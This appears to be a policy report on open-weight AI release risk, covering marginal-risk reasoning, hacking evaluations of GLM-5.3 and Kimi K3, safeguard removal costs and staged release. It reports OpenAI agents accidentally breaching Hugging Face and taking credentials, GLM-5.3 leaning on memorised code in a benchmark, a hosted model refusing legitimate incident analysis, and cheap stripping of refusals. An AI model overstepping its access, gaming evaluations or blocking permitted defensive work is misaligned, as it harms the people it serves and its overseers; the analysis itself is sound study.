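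A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, points out that a developer could also avoid the limit by moving in smaller steps. A model adding 15 percent would fail the test, but three successive models each adding just under 5 percent would pass, with about the same total increase. The post suggests that a limit on the rate of increase would make more sense, but its author had not seen anyone propose one. Such a limit would have to cover the whole industry, since ten companies that each add 1 percent in a month together add about 10 percent.

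Some of the increase may go unnoticed. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their tests had an uncertainty of several percentage points. A developer could reasonably dismiss a 3-point lead over existing models as noise, but if ten developers in a row dismissed a real 3-point lead, the last model would be 30 points ahead of the original baseline. Open releases can also speed up later ones. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training.

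The objection depends on each release adding some risk. If ten models in a row are no more capable or easier to use than what is already public, the total risk does not rise. In practice, it is hard to tell a release that adds no risk from one that adds a little.

### When the least careful developer sets the baseline

When a developer compares its model with competitors' models, the baseline includes models from the developers who tested least. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not publish tests comparable to OpenAI's, yet their models helped to justify the release of gpt-oss-120b. Williams and colleagues warn that such comparisons let the least responsible company set the industry's standard. One company's careless release can lower the marginal risk of every other company's next model, and competition gives those companies a reason to take advantage of this.

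At least six of the 13 companies that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to competitors' models in this way, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Those conditions should slow a race to the bottom, but they also require OpenAI to know how dangerous the competitor's model is and how well the competitor's safeguards work. If the model is open-weight, OpenAI can at least test it directly.

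Other industries rarely accept this reasoning. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

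A commenter on the LessWrong post gave a more extreme example, about AI that escapes human control. Three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building a superintelligent AI, and the first one built has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. The total risk is about 89 percent. With only two developers it would be about 86 percent, so each of the three can say that it adds less than 3 percentage points.

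Expected releases create a similar problem. If two developers hold equally dangerous models and each believes the other is about to publish, each can conclude that its own release would add almost no risk. Both then publish, although neither might have done so alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that counting competitors' future models in the baseline could make every company reckless in this way.

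### What withholding prevents, and where absolute limits help

Defenders of marginal risk reply that withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already public. GLM-5.2 had been available for about a month when Thinking Machines released Inkling. If the company had withheld Inkling, hackers could have used GLM-5.2 instead, and legitimate users would have gone without Inkling. The accumulation argument shows that developers following the rule can together produce a bad result, but not that any one of them could have prevented it by withholding a model that added no risk.

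The reply is only as good as the claim that the models are equal. Williams and colleagues, writing about companies that lower their safeguards to match a competitor's, name three conditions that apply to open releases as well:

- Misusers have to know about the existing model.
- They have to be able to switch to it easily.
- They must gain nothing from using the two models together.

Switching between open models is often easy because the same sites host most of them, but a version that runs on cheaper hardware can reach new people even if it scores no higher. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone. For accidents, such as harmful health advice, the damage may grow with the number of users even if an equally bad model already exists.

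Models that are equal at release may differ later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that a comparison at release cannot establish how much harm will follow, partly because other people will fine-tune the model. It recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. A new evaluation can warn defenders and inform the next release decision, although the released weights cannot be recalled.

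Developers can also set an absolute limit beside the marginal one. In the incidents example, suppose a developer may release a model only if it adds no more than 5 percent to yearly incidents and keeps the total below 150. The eighth release brings the total to 148. The ninth would bring it to 155, so the developer must withhold it, even though it adds no more in percentage terms than each earlier release. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk so that a series of open releases does not gradually raise risk to a dangerous level without any single large jump.

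Absolute risk is harder to estimate because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence of their likelihood. Companies therefore mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as OpenAI's High level. Outsiders can seldom check these thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it reviewed below 25 percent on stating, in terms others could verify, how much risk the company would accept.

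An absolute limit also causes a problem once somebody has broken it. If a careless developer publishes a model that takes the total to 170 incidents, the limit blocks every later release, including models that would add no incidents. Making an exception for those models would be reasonable, but it would again let the careless developer determine what others may publish. A government could avoid part of this problem by applying the limit to every developer before release, but only within its jurisdiction.

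OpenAI judged that gpt-oss passed both tests, while Thinking Machines relied on the marginal comparison for Inkling and said it would publish stop conditions later. Neither release required a choice between the tests. A developer must choose between them when a model is dangerous enough to fail an absolute test but no more dangerous than one already public. Withholding that model would do little to reduce misuse, and strengthening defences against the public one may be more useful.

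## Offence, defence and the economics of misuse

Marginal risk is how much a release adds to what misusers can already do, but the people defending against them get the same model. The offence-defence balance describes whether a widely held capability helps attackers or defenders more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks and found that growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

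A simplified version of their argument for software uses invented numbers. A program has 20 flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them separately, and each side has the same chance *x* of finding any given flaw. Defenders fix the flaws they find, and the fixes reach a share *s* of machines. The average number of flaws that attackers can use against a typical machine is

20 × *x* × (1 − *s* × *x*)

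| Chance of finding each flaw | All machines get the fixes | 70% of machines get the fixes | No fix exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 6.50 | 10.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 6.37 | 19.00 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 6.08 | 19.80 |

If all machines get the fixes, better search tools at first leave defenders worse off, because attackers find many flaws that defenders have missed. Once both sides find nearly every flaw, defenders gain the advantage, because they have fixed almost all the flaws that attackers know about. Most of that advantage disappears if 30 percent of machines miss the fixes. If no fix exists, better tools help only attackers.

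Publishing a capable model raises both attackers' and defenders' chances of finding software flaws. Whether that helps defenders depends on how thoroughly people have already searched the software and how reliably its users update it. The formula leaves out timing, which usually hurts defenders because attackers can exploit a flaw before a fix arrives.

### When publication helps attackers more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders: whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can understand and apply it, and whether defenders can find a fix and get it to everyone who needs it. Computer security researchers have long favoured disclosure because software is comparatively easy to fix, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this reasoning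 may not apply to other fields. The table applies these factors to an open-weight model.

| Question | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the help anyway? | Often, from earlier open models or by misusing closed ones | Partly: much is in published papers, but some practical know-how is not |
| Can they use it? | Increasingly, because the model can carry out much of the work itself | Only with materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
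| Does a fix exist? | Usually, once somebody has found the flaw | Sometimes a vaccine or treatment, after long development |
| Does the fix spread? | Within hours to some machines, and never to others | Slowly, through factories, clinics and people willing to be treated |

Even for software, getting a fix to everyone can be difficult. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word leaked early and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites while they applied the fixes. Large organisations had to do this even though defenders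 had found the flaws first and fixes existed.

### How well GLM-5.3 can hack

The most detailed evidence on an open-weight model's hacking ability comes from tests of GLM-5.3. Several organisations tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to write an exploit, code that uses a flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants.

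Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model it had released only to vetted users. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 percent), according to *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026), a post on the blog of the hosting company Donweb. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.5 percentage points.

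Anthropic also tested models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal benchmark built on flaws in open-source software. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. That fits CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found those two models similarly capable at hacking.

CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, or 61 percent. This looks far higher than Anthropic's score, but Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while CAISI gave partial credit for intermediate steps, such as making the program crash in a controlled way. CAISI also gave the model three tries at each flaw and kept the best. A model with a 12 percent chance of a complete exploit on each independent try would have a 32 percent chance of at least one in three tries.

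Japan's AI Safety Institute, which allowed one try per flaw, published results for both measures. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports them alongside figures from Z.ai and CAISI for comparison.

| Tester | What the tester counted | GLM-5.3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits, as a share of all attempts | 12% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Flaws for which one attempt let the model run code of its choice | 7 of 41, or 17% |
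| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Average points, one attempt per flaw | 8.34 of 16, or 52% |
| Z.ai | Average points | About 8.7 of 16, or 54% |
| CAISI | Average points, best of three attempts per flaw | About 9.8 of 16, or 61% |

In the Japanese institute's first run of the test, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80. The institute found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. It then changed three settings that govern how the testing software handles the model's reasoning, including whether it feeds earlier reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. Attackers can change the same settings, so a low score is much weaker evidence about an open-weight model's abilities than a high one.

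High scores have limits too. The institute ran V8 without the sandbox that confines it in a real browser, so taking over V8 would not by itself give an attacker control of a computer. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen descriptions of them during training. In a different test, the AI security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. The memorised code gave the model an early clue in some runs and confirmed what the model had already found in others.

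Memorisation cannot explain everything GLM-5.3 did. Anthropic paired the model for a day with a human expert, who spent less than an hour on the work. GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker. This is a single demonstration with an expert present, but it is much closer to a real attack than the benchmark is.

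Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on earlier ones and recover from mistakes. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines, wrote and repaired its own tools and extracted the target data. It failed the other ten on every attempt, so it is not yet a dependable substitute for a skilled team.

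### Kimi K3's test and the role of safeguards

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. K3's score came entirely from intermediate steps, because it never managed to run code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

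The institutes also ran a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, on a corporate network of about 20 machines. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

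The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and contained a deliberate route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in. Many real organisations have small, weakly defended networks.

The institutes switched off the American models' provider-side safeguards to measure their full ability, which customers cannot do. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. The practical gap between K3 and the closed models is therefore smaller for a misuser than the gap in their scores.

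Removing K3's safeguards would probably cost more than removing those of the smaller GLM-5.3, yet K3 is less capable at hacking, and both models' safeguards do little to prevent hacking anyway. Irregular used GLM-5.3 exactly as Z.ai released it, and the model refused none of the 13 attacks.

### What an attack costs besides removal

An exploit is cheap to produce with GLM-5.3. Anthropic reportedly spent $20.40 to get one for a publicly known flaw. The Japanese institute's 41 tasks ran for 74.5 hours and cost an estimated $679.28 in usage fees, or $16.57 each. Seven ended with the model running code of its choice, so each such success cost about $97, including the failures. Anyone who spent $4,400 removing GLM-5.3's refusals could have bought about 45 of these successes with that money.

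Some attackers do not pay to run the model. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute points to reports of attackers installing open-weight models on hijacked cloud accounts, leaving the owners with the bill. The hardware needed for a very large model is therefore less of an obstacle to people who already break into computers than to everyone else.

A working exploit is only part of a profitable crime. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes a market that supplies much of the rest, including payment channels, marketplaces for attack tools, and brokers who sell access to networks. In the earlier invented example, a gang that removed a model's safeguards itself spent $5,000 on the removal, or 7 percent of its $70,000 total. With a shared copy, the proportion fell below 0.01 percent.

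Saxe thinks that no single task is the bottleneck for most of this economy, but that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. Suppose an attack takes a gang 100 hours, 20 for breaking in and 80 for everything else. A model that did the break-in instantly would score higher on exploit benchmarks but save the gang only 20 hours, while one that halved the time for every task would save 50.

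Lack of skill also limits what criminals can do with a model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that attackers wanted to do more with AI than they were able to, and that the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were not very good. GLM-5.3 is much better at developing exploits than the open models available then. It may also need less guidance, in which case criminals will need less skill to use it.

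Cashing out is harder to automate because it depends on banks, exchanges and accomplices. Governments can raise its cost whatever happens to model weights. They can also disrupt the services criminals share, as police did in Operation Endgame, an international campaign that recently broke up a network spreading fake software updates. But Lawfare compares such takedowns to mowing the lawn. Police have to keep repeating them to keep criminals' costs up.

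For most financially motivated hackers, removing safeguards is a small share of the total cost, and often costs nothing. It could be a meaningful share for someone working alone with a new model before anybody has published a copy without safeguards, a period that lasted only days for GLM-5.3.

### Whether open models favour defenders

Defenders have some advantages in using AI to search for flaws. They can examine their private source code, search before they ship a product, and protect many users with one fix. Vetted users of Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai says its models found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

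These numbers show that capable models help defenders, but they are poor evidence for publishing weights. Mythos Preview's users had restricted access to a closed model, and Z.ai announced its count before it released GLM-5.3's weights. A better measure would be how many flaws independent defenders have found and fixed with the downloaded model, especially defenders who were not in any vetted programme.

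The best-known example of open weights helping defenders is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. During a test, OpenAI's agents accidentally attacked the company's systems, carried out tens of thousands of automated actions and obtained some datasets and credentials. Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyse the logs, but the model refused on safety grounds. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines without sending credentials or attack data to anyone else.

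In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, argues from this case that open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as requests for detailed help with clearly criminal acts. But he compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend more on the user than on the design, and he would put more effort into responsible use than into making models safe.

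Hugging Face benefited from using a model that did not refuse its requests and that it could run privately. A provider could offer the first benefit without publishing weights, by verifying security teams and loosening the limits for them. That would have helped Hugging Face only if it had been verified before the attack, since a company under attack can't wait for approval. Privacy is harder to match, because the customer would still have to send its data to someone else's servers.

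Cheap removal also helps defenders. A security team whose model refuses to examine malicious code can remove the refusals or download a copy without them. High removal costs would keep small teams from doing this. The benefit is smaller for teams that can get a closed model with looser limits, or that use a model such as GLM-5.2, which seldom refuses security work.

Ng also emphasizes that a closed model carried out the attack. This is a good reason to doubt that closed models are safe, but it does not show that open ones are safer. OpenAI could stop its agents and study what they had done. If someone had run equally capable agents from downloaded weights, nobody else could have cut off their access to the model.

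In the long run, defenders' advantage depends on repairing flaws as well as finding them. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a steep rise in disclosed flaws and cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks are overstretched. If repair is the bottleneck, finding another thousand flaws adds to the queue without making anyone safer, and attackers learn from each disclosure where to look. Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own desk, and should concentrate on securing public and private systems. That advice is sound whether or not developers keep publishing weights, because closed models also find flaws faster than people repair them.

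### What the absence of known attacks can show

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on October 6, 2026 that the warnings about GLM-5.3 had not come true. He said the model had crossed the threshold of ability that people associated with Mythos and its weights had been public for more than a month, but there was little public evidence that anything had changed. Blanco likewise found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3. Lambert also suggested that if somebody had accidentally released Claude Mythos as an open model, there would have been more incidents but the world would have been more or less fine. He added that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer would take years.

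The absence of public reports linking GLM-5.3 to attacks is weaker evidence that none occurred if investigators rarely identify the model behind an attack. Suppose criminals had carried out ten serious attacks with GLM-5.3 by early October. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of being publicly traced to the model, the chance that none had been traced would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. With a 5 percent chance for each attack, it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

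The lower figure seems more realistic for a model that people run privately. A victim sees the malicious code and the network traffic, but rarely the model that produced them. This also weakens another of Lambert's points, that public information ties most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models rather than open ones. Companies that host closed models can see their customers' misuse and publish reports about it, but nobody can do the same for a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

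Still, GLM-5.3 probably did not cause an immediate catastrophe, because a wave of attacks that shut down hospitals or power grids would have been obvious even if nobody could name the model. The lack of reports is only weak evidence against a moderate rise in theft and extortion, or against intruders having entered networks without yet acting.

Lambert returned to the question on October 30, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, including the PHP flaws, that people had begun calling "Black October". His best guess was that defenders' work behind the scenes had sped up, and he took the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working. He also mentioned a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but thought it a poor indicator of new harm from AI because the industry has a long history of thefts. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed,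 but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Because researchers had found the PHP flaws with closed models, the episode is better evidence about AI's effect on hacking in general than about the effect of open weights.

To find out what GLM-5.3 has changed, investigators would need to compare rates over time. They could track how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its disclosure, how many victims each gang reaches and how much victims lose, then look for a break in the trend after late August. Even a clear break would be hard to attribute to one model, because closed models improved over the same months.

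### Biology, where no patch can be shipped

Biology is close to the case in which no fix exists in the formula at the start of this section. If a model helps someone find a weakness in the human immune system, nobody can patch it as they would software. Defenders can develop vaccines, screen orders for genetic material and watch for outbreaks, but these measures take months or years to set up and have to work in many countries. An attack that spreads could also harm people far from its target before anyone identified the cause.

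On the other hand, fewer people can use the help, because a biological attack also takes materials and laboratory skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models and the internet, or with the internet alone, on laboratory tasks that together stand in for making a virus from genetic material. About four people (5.2 percent) in the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the other group.

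The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a very large effect of those models on novices, but not a doubling of their success rate.

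Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a different result for written planning. In a small trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The two trials are compatible if 2025 models were better at explaining what to do than at helping a beginner do it.

Removing refusals gives a misuser access to whatever advice the model can offer, so how much it matters in biology depends on how far advice can replace practice. In mid-2025, advice from models could not replace much practice for most novices. Models have improved greatly since then, and a later one might coach a beginner through the mistakes that stopped nearly everyone in the trial by Hong and colleagues. A developer could test this before release by repeating the trial with its own model after removing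 the refusals.

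## Staged release and the assumptions it rests on

Staged release means widening access to a model in steps, for example from vetted partners to a hosted service to public weights. Only the last step is irreversible. If a developer cannot tell whether a model will help attackers more than defenders, it can use the earlier steps to find out and to give defenders a head start.

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI immediately published the smallest version, which had 124 million weights. It withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released a version with 355 million weights in May, then one with 774 million, and finally the full model,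 with 1.5 billion, nine months after the announcement. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI published the two largest versions partly because it had found minimal evidence of misuse.

At each stage of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI published the weights of a model two to three times as large as the last. It could look for misuse of the models already released, but had to guess how much more harmful a larger one would be. GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse requests, so there were no refusals to remove. Today a developer usually gives more and more people access to the same model. The developer knows the model's size and ability from the start, but has to guess what people will do once they can change the weights.

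Staging also depends on keeping the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

In 2026, three attempts to control access to models with strong hacking skills overlapped.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to vetted defenders |
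| June | The US government restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 16 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives it to selected partners |
| August 25 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| September 29 | Anthropic reports that GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview at building exploits |

Thinking Machines, whose founder Mira Murati worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, has made staged release a rule. At each stage, a developer should move only as far towards open weights as its evidence justifies, and should learn from one release before deciding on another. The stages do not have to end in public weights. The company has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether defenders are ready, so two developers could follow the rule and reach opposite decisions. If a hosted trial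 turns up no misuse, one may treat that as support for publishing the weights, while the other may conclude that it still has too little information.

Staged release reduces harm only as far as four assumptions hold:

- The early stages reveal the risks of the last one.
- Defenders use the time.
- No rival publishes an equally capable model first.
- The developer can still decide against the last step.

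### What a hosted trial can reveal

In a hosted trial, people use the model with its refusals and the provider's filters in place. Once the weights are public, the most dangerous users will have a copy with the refusals removed and no filters. If removing the refusals took years or cost millions of dollars, the trial would be a fair preview of the first years after release. When removal costs a few thousand dollars and modified copies appear within days, the trial covers conditions that end almost as soon as the weights are released.

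Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai planned to limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. If those functions are abilities of the model itself, the programme cannot restrict them, because anyone who downloads the weights has them too. According to Axios, Z.ai accepted that it could not control how people would modify or use the model after release. It also spent part of the delay strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards, which mainly protects people who keep using a hosted version.

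Trial participants are also unrepresentative. Developers vet their partners to keep misusers out, so the partners' good behaviour doesn't show what misusers would do. Even a trial open to the public can miss misusers if they are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack. A trial with 10,000 users would have about a 10 percent chance of including any such user, who might behave well because the provider is watching. If a million people later downloaded the model, about ten of them would attempt an attack.

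A hosted trial is better at revealing what the model can do and which uses the developer didn't foresee, and it would reveal more with the safeguards off. The table shows what this would add to the purposes Thinking Machines gives for each stage.

| Stage | Purpose | What a trial with safeguards off would add |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for vetted defenders | Find and fix weaknesses before the public gets the model | How well the model carries out attacks it would normally refuse |
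| Hosted fine-tuning for vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks | How much ability people can add with their own training data |
| Direct study by vetted researchers | Learn how safeguards fail | What removal costs, and how much ability survives it |
| Monitored access for the public | Spot patterns of misuse | What a stripped copy would have answered to the requests the model refused |

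Baptista and Chen describe Anthropic's Mythos 5 as a version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, which only vetted organisations can use. A developer that intends to publish weights could offer its partners the same kind of copy. OpenAI and Thinking Machines have both tested copies trained not to refuse requests, but mostly on benchmarks. Defenders using such a copy on their own systems would learn how it performs against real software.

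*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that a developer planning to publish a model's weights will typically not want to restrict the data customers use for hosted fine-tuning, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data. They would still have reason to avoid a service that records what they do, so the developer would probably learn more by paying testers to attempt misuse.

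Switching off the safeguards for the general public would cause the harm that the trial is meant to prevent. The developer could instead keep them on, collect the requests the model refuses and run those requests privately on a copy without safeguards. This would show the developer what the model would have produced if it hadn't refused, although users would have to agree to this use of their requests.

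Assessing a model takes time. CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each appeared about three weeks after the model's weights were released, whereas Z.ai's trial of GLM-5.3 lasted 11 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that stages have no standard length, but that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### How long the lag gives defenders

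The open-closed lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one. AISI calls it preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get the same ability without the safeguards.

In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. The two ends of the newer range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, including Claude Opus 4.6. In long simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on fewer tests. But a real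 intrusion is more like the long simulations, so the longer lag may be closer to what defenders face.

Other estimates of the lag use different measures. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, uses a similar index for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. CAISI names the closed model that GLM-5.2 most resembles, and the lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

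| Date | Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
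| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

AISI and Barry used different tests, so the lag in hacking did not necessarily grow between July and October. Raschka's three months is for general ability, so it does not show that defenders against hacking have only three months. He also found that the American model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. The three-month figure is the better guide for a developer estimating how soon misusers will have an equivalent model, because misusers can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one.

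Most of these figures measure how long ago a closed model was as good as a new open-weight model is now. A developer deciding whether to hold back a model needs to know how long it will be until somebody publishes one that is equally good. *How far behind are open models?* gives an example from 2024 in which the open-weight DeepSeek R1 reached a score 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview had. It is unclear whether that lag describes the gap between open and closed models when the first model came out or when the second did. The same post points out that the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result. Benchmark organisations usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky result and may make the lag look longer than it is.

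AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict how soon an open-weight model would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. On Anthropic's tests of exploit-building, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview four to five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Barry's result is less alarming, because six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits and less good at the rest of what Epoch's index covers.

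Money can make up for some of the lag. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research, which also measures hacking ability by the length of tasks, found open models 5.7 months behind. The length of task the best models could manage had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models were one doubling behind. But when the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens instead of two million, its limit rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equal to about ten months of progress at that rate. If an open-weight model gained as much from a larger budget, an attacker who spent five times as much could match the best closed model running on the smaller one. Defenders can also spend more, but many won't.

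The lag may also shrink. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, versus every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The trends cover too short a period to be a good basis for forecasts, but a developer planning a release for 2027 would be unwise to assume that the lag measured in 2026 will still hold.

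### Whether that is long enough to patch

The restricted release of Mythos Preview is the clearest attempt to use the lag. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could patch their software before others got a similar model. Thinking Machines compares this to responsible disclosure, the practice of privately telling a software maker about a flaw before making it public.

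The value of a head start depends on how long it takes to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed. In an invented example, defenders need two months to find a flaw and write the fix. Ten percent of machines never get the fix. Among the rest, half of those still without it install it each month.

| Time before attackers get an equal model | Machines still exposed to that flaw |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 100% |
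| 3 months | 55% |
| 4 months | 33% |
| 7 months | 13% |
| 10 months | 10% |

On these assumptions, a third of machines are still exposed after four months, the low end of AISI's range, but only about an eighth are after seven months, the high end. Waiting longer than that would add little, because the machines that remain exposed will never install the fix. Somebody has to replace those machines or shield them in another way.

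The table shows a favourable case for defenders, because it follows a flaw they started looking for on the first day. If they find another flaw three months into a four-month lag and need a month to write the fix, attackers get their model on the day the fix is ready. Organisations outside the vetted group are also worse off, because they cannot search their own systems with the restricted model and depend on the vetted group for fixes.

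It is still uncertain whether defenders made good use of the Mythos Preview period. Fasano and colleagues credit the vetted organisations' work with giving defenders a head start, but the answer depends on how many of the flaws those organisations found had a fix installed on most affected machines by August 25, when people could first download GLM-5.3.

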